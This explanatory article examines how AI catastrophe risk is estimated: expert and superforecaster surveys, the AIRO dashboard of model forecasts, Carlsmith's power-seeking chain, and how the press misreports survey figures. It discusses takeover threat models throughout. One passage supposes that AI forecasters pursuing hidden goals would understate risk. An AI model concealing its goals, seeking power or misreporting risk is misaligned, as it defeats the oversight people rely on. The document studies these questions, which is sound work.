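| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI specialists gave for the same kind of event in the 2022 tournament. This is only weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the tournament's specialists were a different and much smaller group. The superforecasters' 2.4% is close to the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in the tournament.

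The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times higher (1% compared with 0.08%). In their rationales, optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

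Panelists considered a smaller disaster far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which for the experts implies about a 31% chance by that year (0.62 × 0.5). They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

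The superforecasters were therefore more worried than the experts about the smaller event and less worried about the catastrophe. General optimism about AI can't explain both answers. The superforecasters may think it is very hard for any cause to kill more than 800 million people.

Experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The share depends partly on which catastrophes people attribute to AI. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it will play some part in almost any future war or pandemic, while others saw nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers.

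Other questions in the wave will have answers much sooner. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

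### What a conditional forecast adds

An overall estimate combines two opinions, one about how fast AI will advance and one about how dangerous each speed would be. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and agreed with the experts' conditional figures would put the risk by 2050 at:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

Two people can both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% but disagree about how dangerous rapid progress would be. One might be unsure that progress will be rapid but think it would carry a 5% risk. The other might be sure that progress will be rapid but think it carries only a 2% risk. News that AI was advancing rapidly would raise the first person's estimate to 5% and leave the second person's unchanged. Their disagreement shows only when they are asked how likely catastrophe is if progress is rapid.

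Conditional answers can also help explain why two groups disagree. According to Insider.gr, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates both roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. The experts' estimate was therefore still about twice the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same speed, which suggests that the groups disagree mainly about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

The figures don't measure the effect of slowing AI down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to explain why. Voters may vote out a government because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy "if the opposition wins" doesn't show that the opposition would harm it. Similarly, AI progress may be rapid because companies are racing and governments have chosen not to interfere. Some of the extra risk would then come from the race or the lack of rules, and slowing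 progress by other means might not remove it.

### A share reported as a probability

The 25% chance of rapid progress in the example is close to a figure that LEAP published in November 2025. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, and a moderate scenario made up the rest. However, the survey had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. It had not asked them for the probability of any scenario.

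An expected share of votes is different from a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote has a much higher than 55% chance of winning. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose rapid progress if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they expect is 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), while the most likely share is 10%. Either would be a reasonable answer to the question, but both differ from the 20% probability the panelist assigns to rapid progress.

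The institute asked about votes so that the organizers could score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's answers. After critics pointed out the error, the institute changed the report, which by early December 2025 stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction fixed the description but left problems in the data. The scenarios filled several pages, and at least one superforecaster later said they had answered as if the question asked for a probability. The 23% therefore mixes answers to at least two different questions, and nobody knows how many others misread it the same way. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described also had no lower option to choose.

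A later question, in Wave 8, avoided the main problem by asking for a probability. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. That answer still depends on what panelists expect their colleagues to believe.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

A monthly survey can take weeks to run, and people get tired of answering. On September 11, 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts made by AI models.

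The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability, and allows only one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model works separately, chooses its own web searches, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO then takes the unweighted median of the four forecasts, and repeats the process every week.

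The main question is about a global catastrophe, with deadlines from six months away to 2100. A separate question covers human disempowerment, and others cover smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. For these smaller harms, economic damage can count in place of deaths, so a forecast for the 100,000-death level also covers an incident that kills nobody but costs $220 billion. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in including smaller losses, because people can observe them and they may be informative about the larger risks.

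The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, from September 10, beside those of the LEAP experts.

| Global catastrophe | AIRO, by 2050 | LEAP experts, by 2050 | AIRO, by 2100 | LEAP experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 6% | 2% | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause | 8.5% | 4.2% | 19% | 10% |

AIRO gave a 0.47% probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030, compared with the experts' 0.3%. The difference grows for later deadlines, and almost all of it comes from the AI forecasts. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 2.5% for other causes by 2050 in AIRO and 2.2% among the experts. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but it suggests that the models' and experts' forecasts are largely similar for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

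The four models' forecasts about AI for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. Given that median and maximum, the middle two forecasts must both be at least 4.5%, so Opus 5's forecast was well below the other three.

With only four forecasts, one model can change the median a lot. By September 23, when the Financial Times published Harford's article, the figure for 2050 had fallen below 5%, while the figures for any cause and for 2030 were still 8.5% and under 0.5%, respectively. If the four forecasts had been 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, for example, a single model changing its answer from 7% to 4% would have lowered the median from 6% to 4.5%. A change from one week to the next is therefore weak evidence that the world has become safer or more dangerous.

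AIRO also measures how its risk forecasts change with AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score any AI system will have on the capabilities index in six months, then forecasts the risks again assuming a higher or lower score than expected. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their predictions, the estimate for catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

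### Evidence that AI models can forecast

The institute's main argument for trusting these numbers is that AI models have become good forecasters. It runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that scores AI systems' answers to questions about real events once the outcomes are known. Some questions come from data series such as stock prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model.

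By July 2026, several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, had also overtaken them on the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. This was earlier than the superforecasters had expected in a LEAP wave published in February, when their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028.

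Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise, although they normally forecast in teams. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores statistically to compare them. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

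Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench gives the models current market prices, and that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat the prices it received. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so equal scores on those questions may partly show that the models and the superforecasters both stayed close to the market's good estimate. No such price exists for extinction or for a catastrophe in 2050.

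Tests on past events are also weak because a model may have come across the answer in its training data or in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, concludes that such leaks and luck had not been ruled out as explanations for claims of parity. Live competitions avoid the leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines, in early September 2026. But that was a single contest, and Metaculus, as cited by Good Judgment, says its professional forecasters have led AI models by a large margin in all of its quarterly competitions.

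Even a clear win for Cassi's system on such questions wouldn't directly show how well AIRO forecasts. Cassi's system is specialized and combines several models, while AIRO gives general-purpose models a set of search tools. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the general models are about six months behind the specialized ones.

### From short-range questions to catastrophe

A larger problem is that the tests use questions that are resolved within weeks or months, while AIRO's forecasts extend to 2100. Nobody has yet tested AI models on forecasts of that length, and the results would take decades to arrive. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute also found that AI models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, partly because they seemed to misunderstand the idea of a conditional. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to measure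 this weakness. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see what effect the change had.

AI progress has been especially hard to forecast, for both people and AI models. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. The models raise their estimates of catastrophe when they assume higher scores, so if they keep underestimating how fast AI improves, AIRO's figures are probably too low by its own reasoning. Prompting a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve the problem. Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the model then gives higher numbers for everything to do with AI without working out the consequences.

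The forecasts also aren't independent of human opinion. The models learned from text that includes years of argument about p(doom), and their searches can return LEAP's results, Hinton's interviews and news reports about Hubinger. If AIRO's forecasts matched the experts', that might only be because the models' training data or search results included the experts' opinions. The models' figure for 2050 was three times LEAP's, so they don't simply copy LEAP, but they could be averaging its low numbers with the much higher ones that AI researchers give in public. The rationales and lists of sources may help outsiders check this.

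Finally, the models are forecasting the effects of systems like themselves. Companies train their models in how to talk about AI and its dangers, and a model trained to sound reassuring may give lower probabilities than one trained to sound concerned. This could explain some of the fivefold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which could search the same web. Two companies made all four models, so most of them may share a bias. Taking the median protects against one unusual model but not against a shared bias. The problem would be most serious if AI systems were pursuing goals of their own and hiding them, as some researchers fear, because such systems would have a reason to report a low risk.

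Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises LEAP and co-wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), considers the panel extremely valuable and generally supports putting numbers on forecasts. He makes an exception for the probability that AI destroys humanity, because no tested method or model exists for estimating it.

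## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Without a tested model of AI catastrophe, several researchers have built estimates out of smaller ones. They list events that would all have to happen, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities together. Small differences in the inputs have a large effect on the result. Six steps at 80% each give 26% (0.8⁶), while six steps at 65% each give 7.5%.

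Some chains are very short. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told ABC News that he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so his other inputs must have lowered the result by about a fifth or more.

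### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used a longer chain to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

Carlsmith's first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. It also makes plans, and its model of the world includes what it could achieve by gaining power over people. He gave this premise 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, and invited readers to substitute their own.

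He then put the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems at 80%, because planning is useful for so many tasks. The other 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialized tools will do the same work.

The third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive enough for somebody to deploy anyway. A system counts as safe here if it would never seek power in unintended ways in any situation it met after deployment. Carlsmith gave this premise a 40% chance of being true. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems.

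If all this is true, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that deployed systems would seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage. Smaller accidents might prompt people to act first, but he doubted that countries would coordinate, and he expected reckless developers to put pressure on careful ones. He gave a 40% chance that the problem would then grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he did not think that much damage had to lead to a permanent loss of power. He gave a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, though he admitted he hadn't thought very much about that premise.

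0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His best guess varied with his mood, from 1% to 10%.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but left the six original numbers unchanged. Modest increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the total.

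### What the reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the report and give their own estimates. Twelve reviews are public, with overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77% and a median of about 3%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also collected answers from 21 superforecasters. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with Carlsmith's numbers and with those of two reviewers who disagreed strongly, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

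| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
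| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, yet the two nearly agree about when APS systems will be possible. Most of the gap comes from the difficulty of building safe systems, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and from disempowerment, where they differ by a factor of 190.

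The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps and much lower ones for the last three. They apparently thought people would probably build dangerous systems but would contain the damage. Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little in response. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

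The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. A group's medians needn't multiply exactly. That doesn't explain the gap in Kokotajlo's estimates, which come from one person. His steps multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. In his review, he raised the concern that the method produces answers that are too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

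Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each (0.5⁶ ≈ 2%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

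A low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, when Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to judge the late stages by what he believed in 2015. A candidate who had already won four times would probably be much stronger than Silver had thought, and so more likely to win again. Arbital warns that even people who know they should make this adjustment tend to adjust too little.

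People also tend to give each step a middling probability, so anyone can push the total toward zero by adding steps. They forget, too, that some steps are optional. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all.

The first mistake can be large even when every number looks sensible on its own. Suppose six steps toward catastrophe all depend on how well society copes with new technology. If it copes badly, each step has a 90% chance, and if it copes well, each has a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely would put any single step at 65%, and multiplying six of those gives 7.5%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

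0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 27%

Multiplying the probabilities gives the same 27% if the person estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Each step that happens is evidence that society is coping badly, so the probabilities should rise along the chain, from 65% to 75%, 82%, 86%, 88% and 89%.

The reviews suggest that Carlsmith's steps are linked in this way. Ten reviewers gave numbers for both the difficulty of building safe systems and disempowerment. The median probability of disempowerment was 80% among the five who thought safe systems would be hardest to build, and 30% among the other five. A general outlook on technology or institutions probably influenced both answers. Someone unsure which outlook is right should therefore give disempowerment a noticeably higher probability after assuming that safe systems are hard to build.

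Carlsmith discussed this objection in his report and tried to test for it by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He thought this was weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. But he didn't think guessing the total directly was safer. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied to a critic that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many separate things have to be true.

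In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defends the method more firmly. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death) would let anyone be revived. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and saw only one realistic route to revival. He added that he hadn't been looking for reasons to doubt cryonics, since he had planned to sign up if the number came out high enough. His best evidence is that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will become customers by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final share. But businesses can usually count how many people complete each step, which nobody can do for AI takeovers.

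### Paths to disaster and paths to safety

A chain of steps can also produce an estimate that is too high. Carlsmith had a background sense that his whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such predictions are usually wrong. The conjunction fallacy can make a detailed story like this seem more likely than it is.

A list of steps toward disaster also focuses readers on what goes wrong and leaves them to think of remedies themselves. The reviewers Ben Levinstein and Neel Nanda both suggested additions. Levinstein wanted more attention to whether well-behaved AI systems could keep the others in check, and Nanda wanted a separate step for early accidents that might serve as warnings. In principle, each conditional probability already accounts for every possible remedy, but people can't account for remedies they haven't thought of.

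Other reviewers thought Carlsmith had broken the wrong outcome into steps. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Eli Lifland argued similarly in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the goal is to reach a situation in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is harder than avoiding one particular disaster.

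If catastrophe requires six steps that each have an 80% chance of happening, its probability is 26%. If survival requires six such steps, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. Someone who tends to give middling probabilities will therefore get a low p(doom) from a list of steps toward catastrophe and a high one from a list of steps toward safety.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same fallacy in the other direction, where listing many separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe can make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the true chance of each is only 2%, the combined chance is 18%.

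### A formula with two routes

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a shorter model that includes two routes to catastrophe. It has four probabilities, each conditional on the events before it:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions
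- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change

Doom follows either from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong, so the model adds the two:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner then looked for values that would roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates. Seven of their nine scenarios are below.

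| Whose estimate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Estimate to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | >95% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 70% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10–25% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
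| Yann LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | <0.01% |

The economists chose the four inputs as illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. Many other combinations of four numbers would give the same total. The estimates also cover different events. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction by 2100, while the formula also counts permanent disempowerment.

The Bengio and Amodei rows have almost the same total, but the probabilities of their steps differ. In the Amodei row, transformative AI is certain to arrive, but people will probably stay in control of it. In the Bengio row, every step has an even chance of happening.

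The formula also shows which changes would reduce p(doom) most under given assumptions. In the Bengio row, halving the chance of a takeover halves p(doom), from 19% to 9%. Halving the chance of bad initial goals lowers it only to 16%, because a system that starts with good goals may still go wrong later. The model assumes that AI is an existential threat only if it takes over. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk.

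### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has used chains of events for a different purpose, to find out which developments people should watch for. McCaslin and colleagues describe how the institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each participant first estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then named events at several earlier dates that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. For each event, they said what their new estimate would be if it happened.

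The result is a conditional tree, whose events only have to be informative about whether the catastrophe will occur, as smoke is about a fire. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, they don't all have to happen for the catastrophe to occur, and they don't have to cause it.

The staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. The institute used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much learning the answer is expected to change a person's estimate of the risk of extinction.

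A question about a shocking event can have little value on this measure if the event is very unlikely. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One event would raise this estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Another would raise it to only 3% but has a 20% chance. Learning whether the first event happens would move the estimate up or down by an average of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the second.

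The highest-ranked question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would reduce a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction by 6.3% on average. The second-ranked question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's freedoms in some country by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Questions about revenue from deep learning, AI systems that developers have to disable for seeking power, and pathogens capable of causing extinction each scored between 1% and 2%.

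The institute also scored ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and the best reached only 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. Answering even the top-ranked question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty.

The ranking mostly shows what would persuade skeptics, because the eight superforecasters thought the risk was low. They also made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. The experts, who put the probability of extinction at 17% on average, were more interested in whether researchers would succeed in aligning AGI. A government that watched only for the skeptics' top signals might not become much more worried until large numbers of people had died.

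### Using the steps without the total

Carlsmith mainly hoped to make disagreement more productive, rather than to promote a particular number. Thorstad and Kokotajlo would gain little from arguing about timelines, but they could usefully discuss how hard it will be to build safe systems. One thinks this will almost certainly not be much harder than building unsafe ones, and the other thinks it probably will be. Researchers can also look for evidence about each step separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's premises to do this, examining separately whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and whether they will seek power to achieve them.

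A chain also makes an estimate easier to update. Someone who thinks that APS systems already exist, and that companies clearly want to build more of them, can replace Carlsmith's 65% and 80% with 100%. Multiplying his other four numbers then gives about 10%. But Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at 40% while noting that 50 years was a long time to make progress on the problem. If the systems have arrived decades early, that 40% is probably too low as well.

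## How answers are combined and reported

A survey produces hundreds of numbers, unlike Carlsmith's chain, which combines one person's judgments into one. Most readers see only a single figure that the organizers or a journalist derived from the survey's answers.

### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 23.2% (116.1 ÷ 5). A third method is the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p becomes p/(1 − p), and 20% becomes 0.25. To combine the answers, multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

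o = (0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065

p = o/(1 + o) ≈ 6.1%

The mean makes sense if one of the five is right and nobody can tell which. Each person then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall risk is the average of their answers. This gives a lot of influence to the person who answered 90%, whose answer accounts for 18 of the 23.2 percentage points.

The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, which protects it against typing errors and people who misread the question. But if five people's answers had a median of 5%, it would stay at 5% even if the two highest answers rose to 99%, which would mean two of the five were almost certain of catastrophe.

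The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratios between people's odds, so a move from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a move from 1% to 9%. It suits a group whose members are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also handles new evidence consistently. If all five people learn something that is twice as likely to be observed when a catastrophe is coming, each person's odds double, and so does the geometric mean. The combined estimate rises from 6.1% to 11.6%, just as it would for one person who started at 6.1%. The mean of the five answers rises from 23.2% to only 28%, while one person who started at 23.2% would move to 37.7%.

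The geometric mean has a weakness of its own, which appears when the extreme answers change.

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| 5% becomes 2% | 2% | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| 90% becomes 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 5% | 23.2% | 0% |

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the other answers are. Analysts who use it therefore have to replace zeros with some small number, and their choice affects the result. Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that many of the 0% and 1% answers in ESPAI might really stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which would not change the median and would hardly change the mean. That change could lower a geometric mean a great deal, though.

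None of the three formulas corrects for people who took their numbers from each other.

In surveys, the mean is usually well above the median. ESPAI's 2023 question about AI advances, for example, had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Answers can be at most 5 points below that median but up to 95 points above it, so a small, very worried minority is enough to produce the gap. If 85 out of 100 people give answers that average 5%, and the other 15 average 80%, the mean is about 16%.

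Neither figure shows that minority, so survey organizers often also report the share of respondents who answered above a threshold such as 10%. This share is easy to understand, but people have had trouble quoting it correctly.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In the 2022 round of ESPAI, 162 people answered the question about failing to control AI, and about half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) made the result famous the following March in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane after half of its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing. They then described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", half of whom put the risk from AI at 10% or more.

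The figure of 700 refers to the 738 people who answered any part of the survey, most of whom never saw the question about control. They had published at one of two conferences the year before, and did not need to have any connection to a leading company. A similar claim would have been accurate for a larger group, since 48% of the 559 people who answered the question about long-run effects gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. But the median answer to the broader extinction question, about "future AI advances", was 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more.

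Harris and Raskin repeated the statistic in a presentation called *The AI Dilemma*. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* counts three mentions, in which they attributed extinction either to future AI systems or to human inability to control them. These two causes resemble two separate survey questions that had different results. Techdirt calls the claim false, but "misleading" would be fairer, because the 10% is a real result from a smaller group and a narrower question than the audience would have assumed.

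Harris's phrase "50 percent of AI researchers" extended the result from the respondents to the whole profession, although 83% of the people contacted had not replied. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* quotes his version under a headline that also omits the 10% figure, leaving only the claim that half of researchers believe AI could cause extinction. The true share who believe this is probably well above half, since it includes anyone who puts the risk at even 0.1%.

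Critics made mistakes as well. The May 2023 fact-check *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* rightly points out that the same survey could support a cheerful headline, because 110 people (20%) gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome. But it puts the response rate at 4%, apparently by dividing the 162 answers to a question about control by the roughly 4,300 people contacted. Most respondents never received that question, and the actual response rate was 17%.

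The fact-check also objects to the airplane comparison. Aircraft engineers can draw on crash records and tests of the plane itself, while the researchers were guessing about systems that did not yet exist. Still, the comparison explains why the number alarms people. Axios made a similar one in September 2026, with Boeing's head of safety in place of the engineers. It noted that people inside an AI lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

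### Coverage of the 2023 survey

News reports on the 2023 round made smaller errors, and some of these errors made researchers look less worried than they were. In that round, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but the New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* reported that 58% believed there was "a 5% chance". Leaving out "at least" hides the 38% of respondents who answered 10% or more. Only about 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%.

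Semafor reported that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but that figure counted respondents whose estimates met a threshold. The wording makes the other 42% seem to disagree, though many of them may have answered 1% or 2%. Gizmodo presented the median as a shared view, with a headline in which researchers say there is a 5% chance of extinction. IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction" on two of the extinction questions, but the means were 16.2% and 14.4%.

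Journalists can quote a source accurately and still repeat its mistakes. IFLScience also quoted a sentence in which up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance. The wording should be "at least 10 percent"; the error comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* itself. Scientific American, in an article critical of the survey, correctly reported the main result in one short sentence: half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

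### Amodei's 25%

Readers can check a headline about a survey against the published question, but a spoken estimate may consist of only a few words. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Dario Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He named no event and no deadline. He was probably speaking loosely, since the two figures add up to 100% and leave no room for a mixed outcome.

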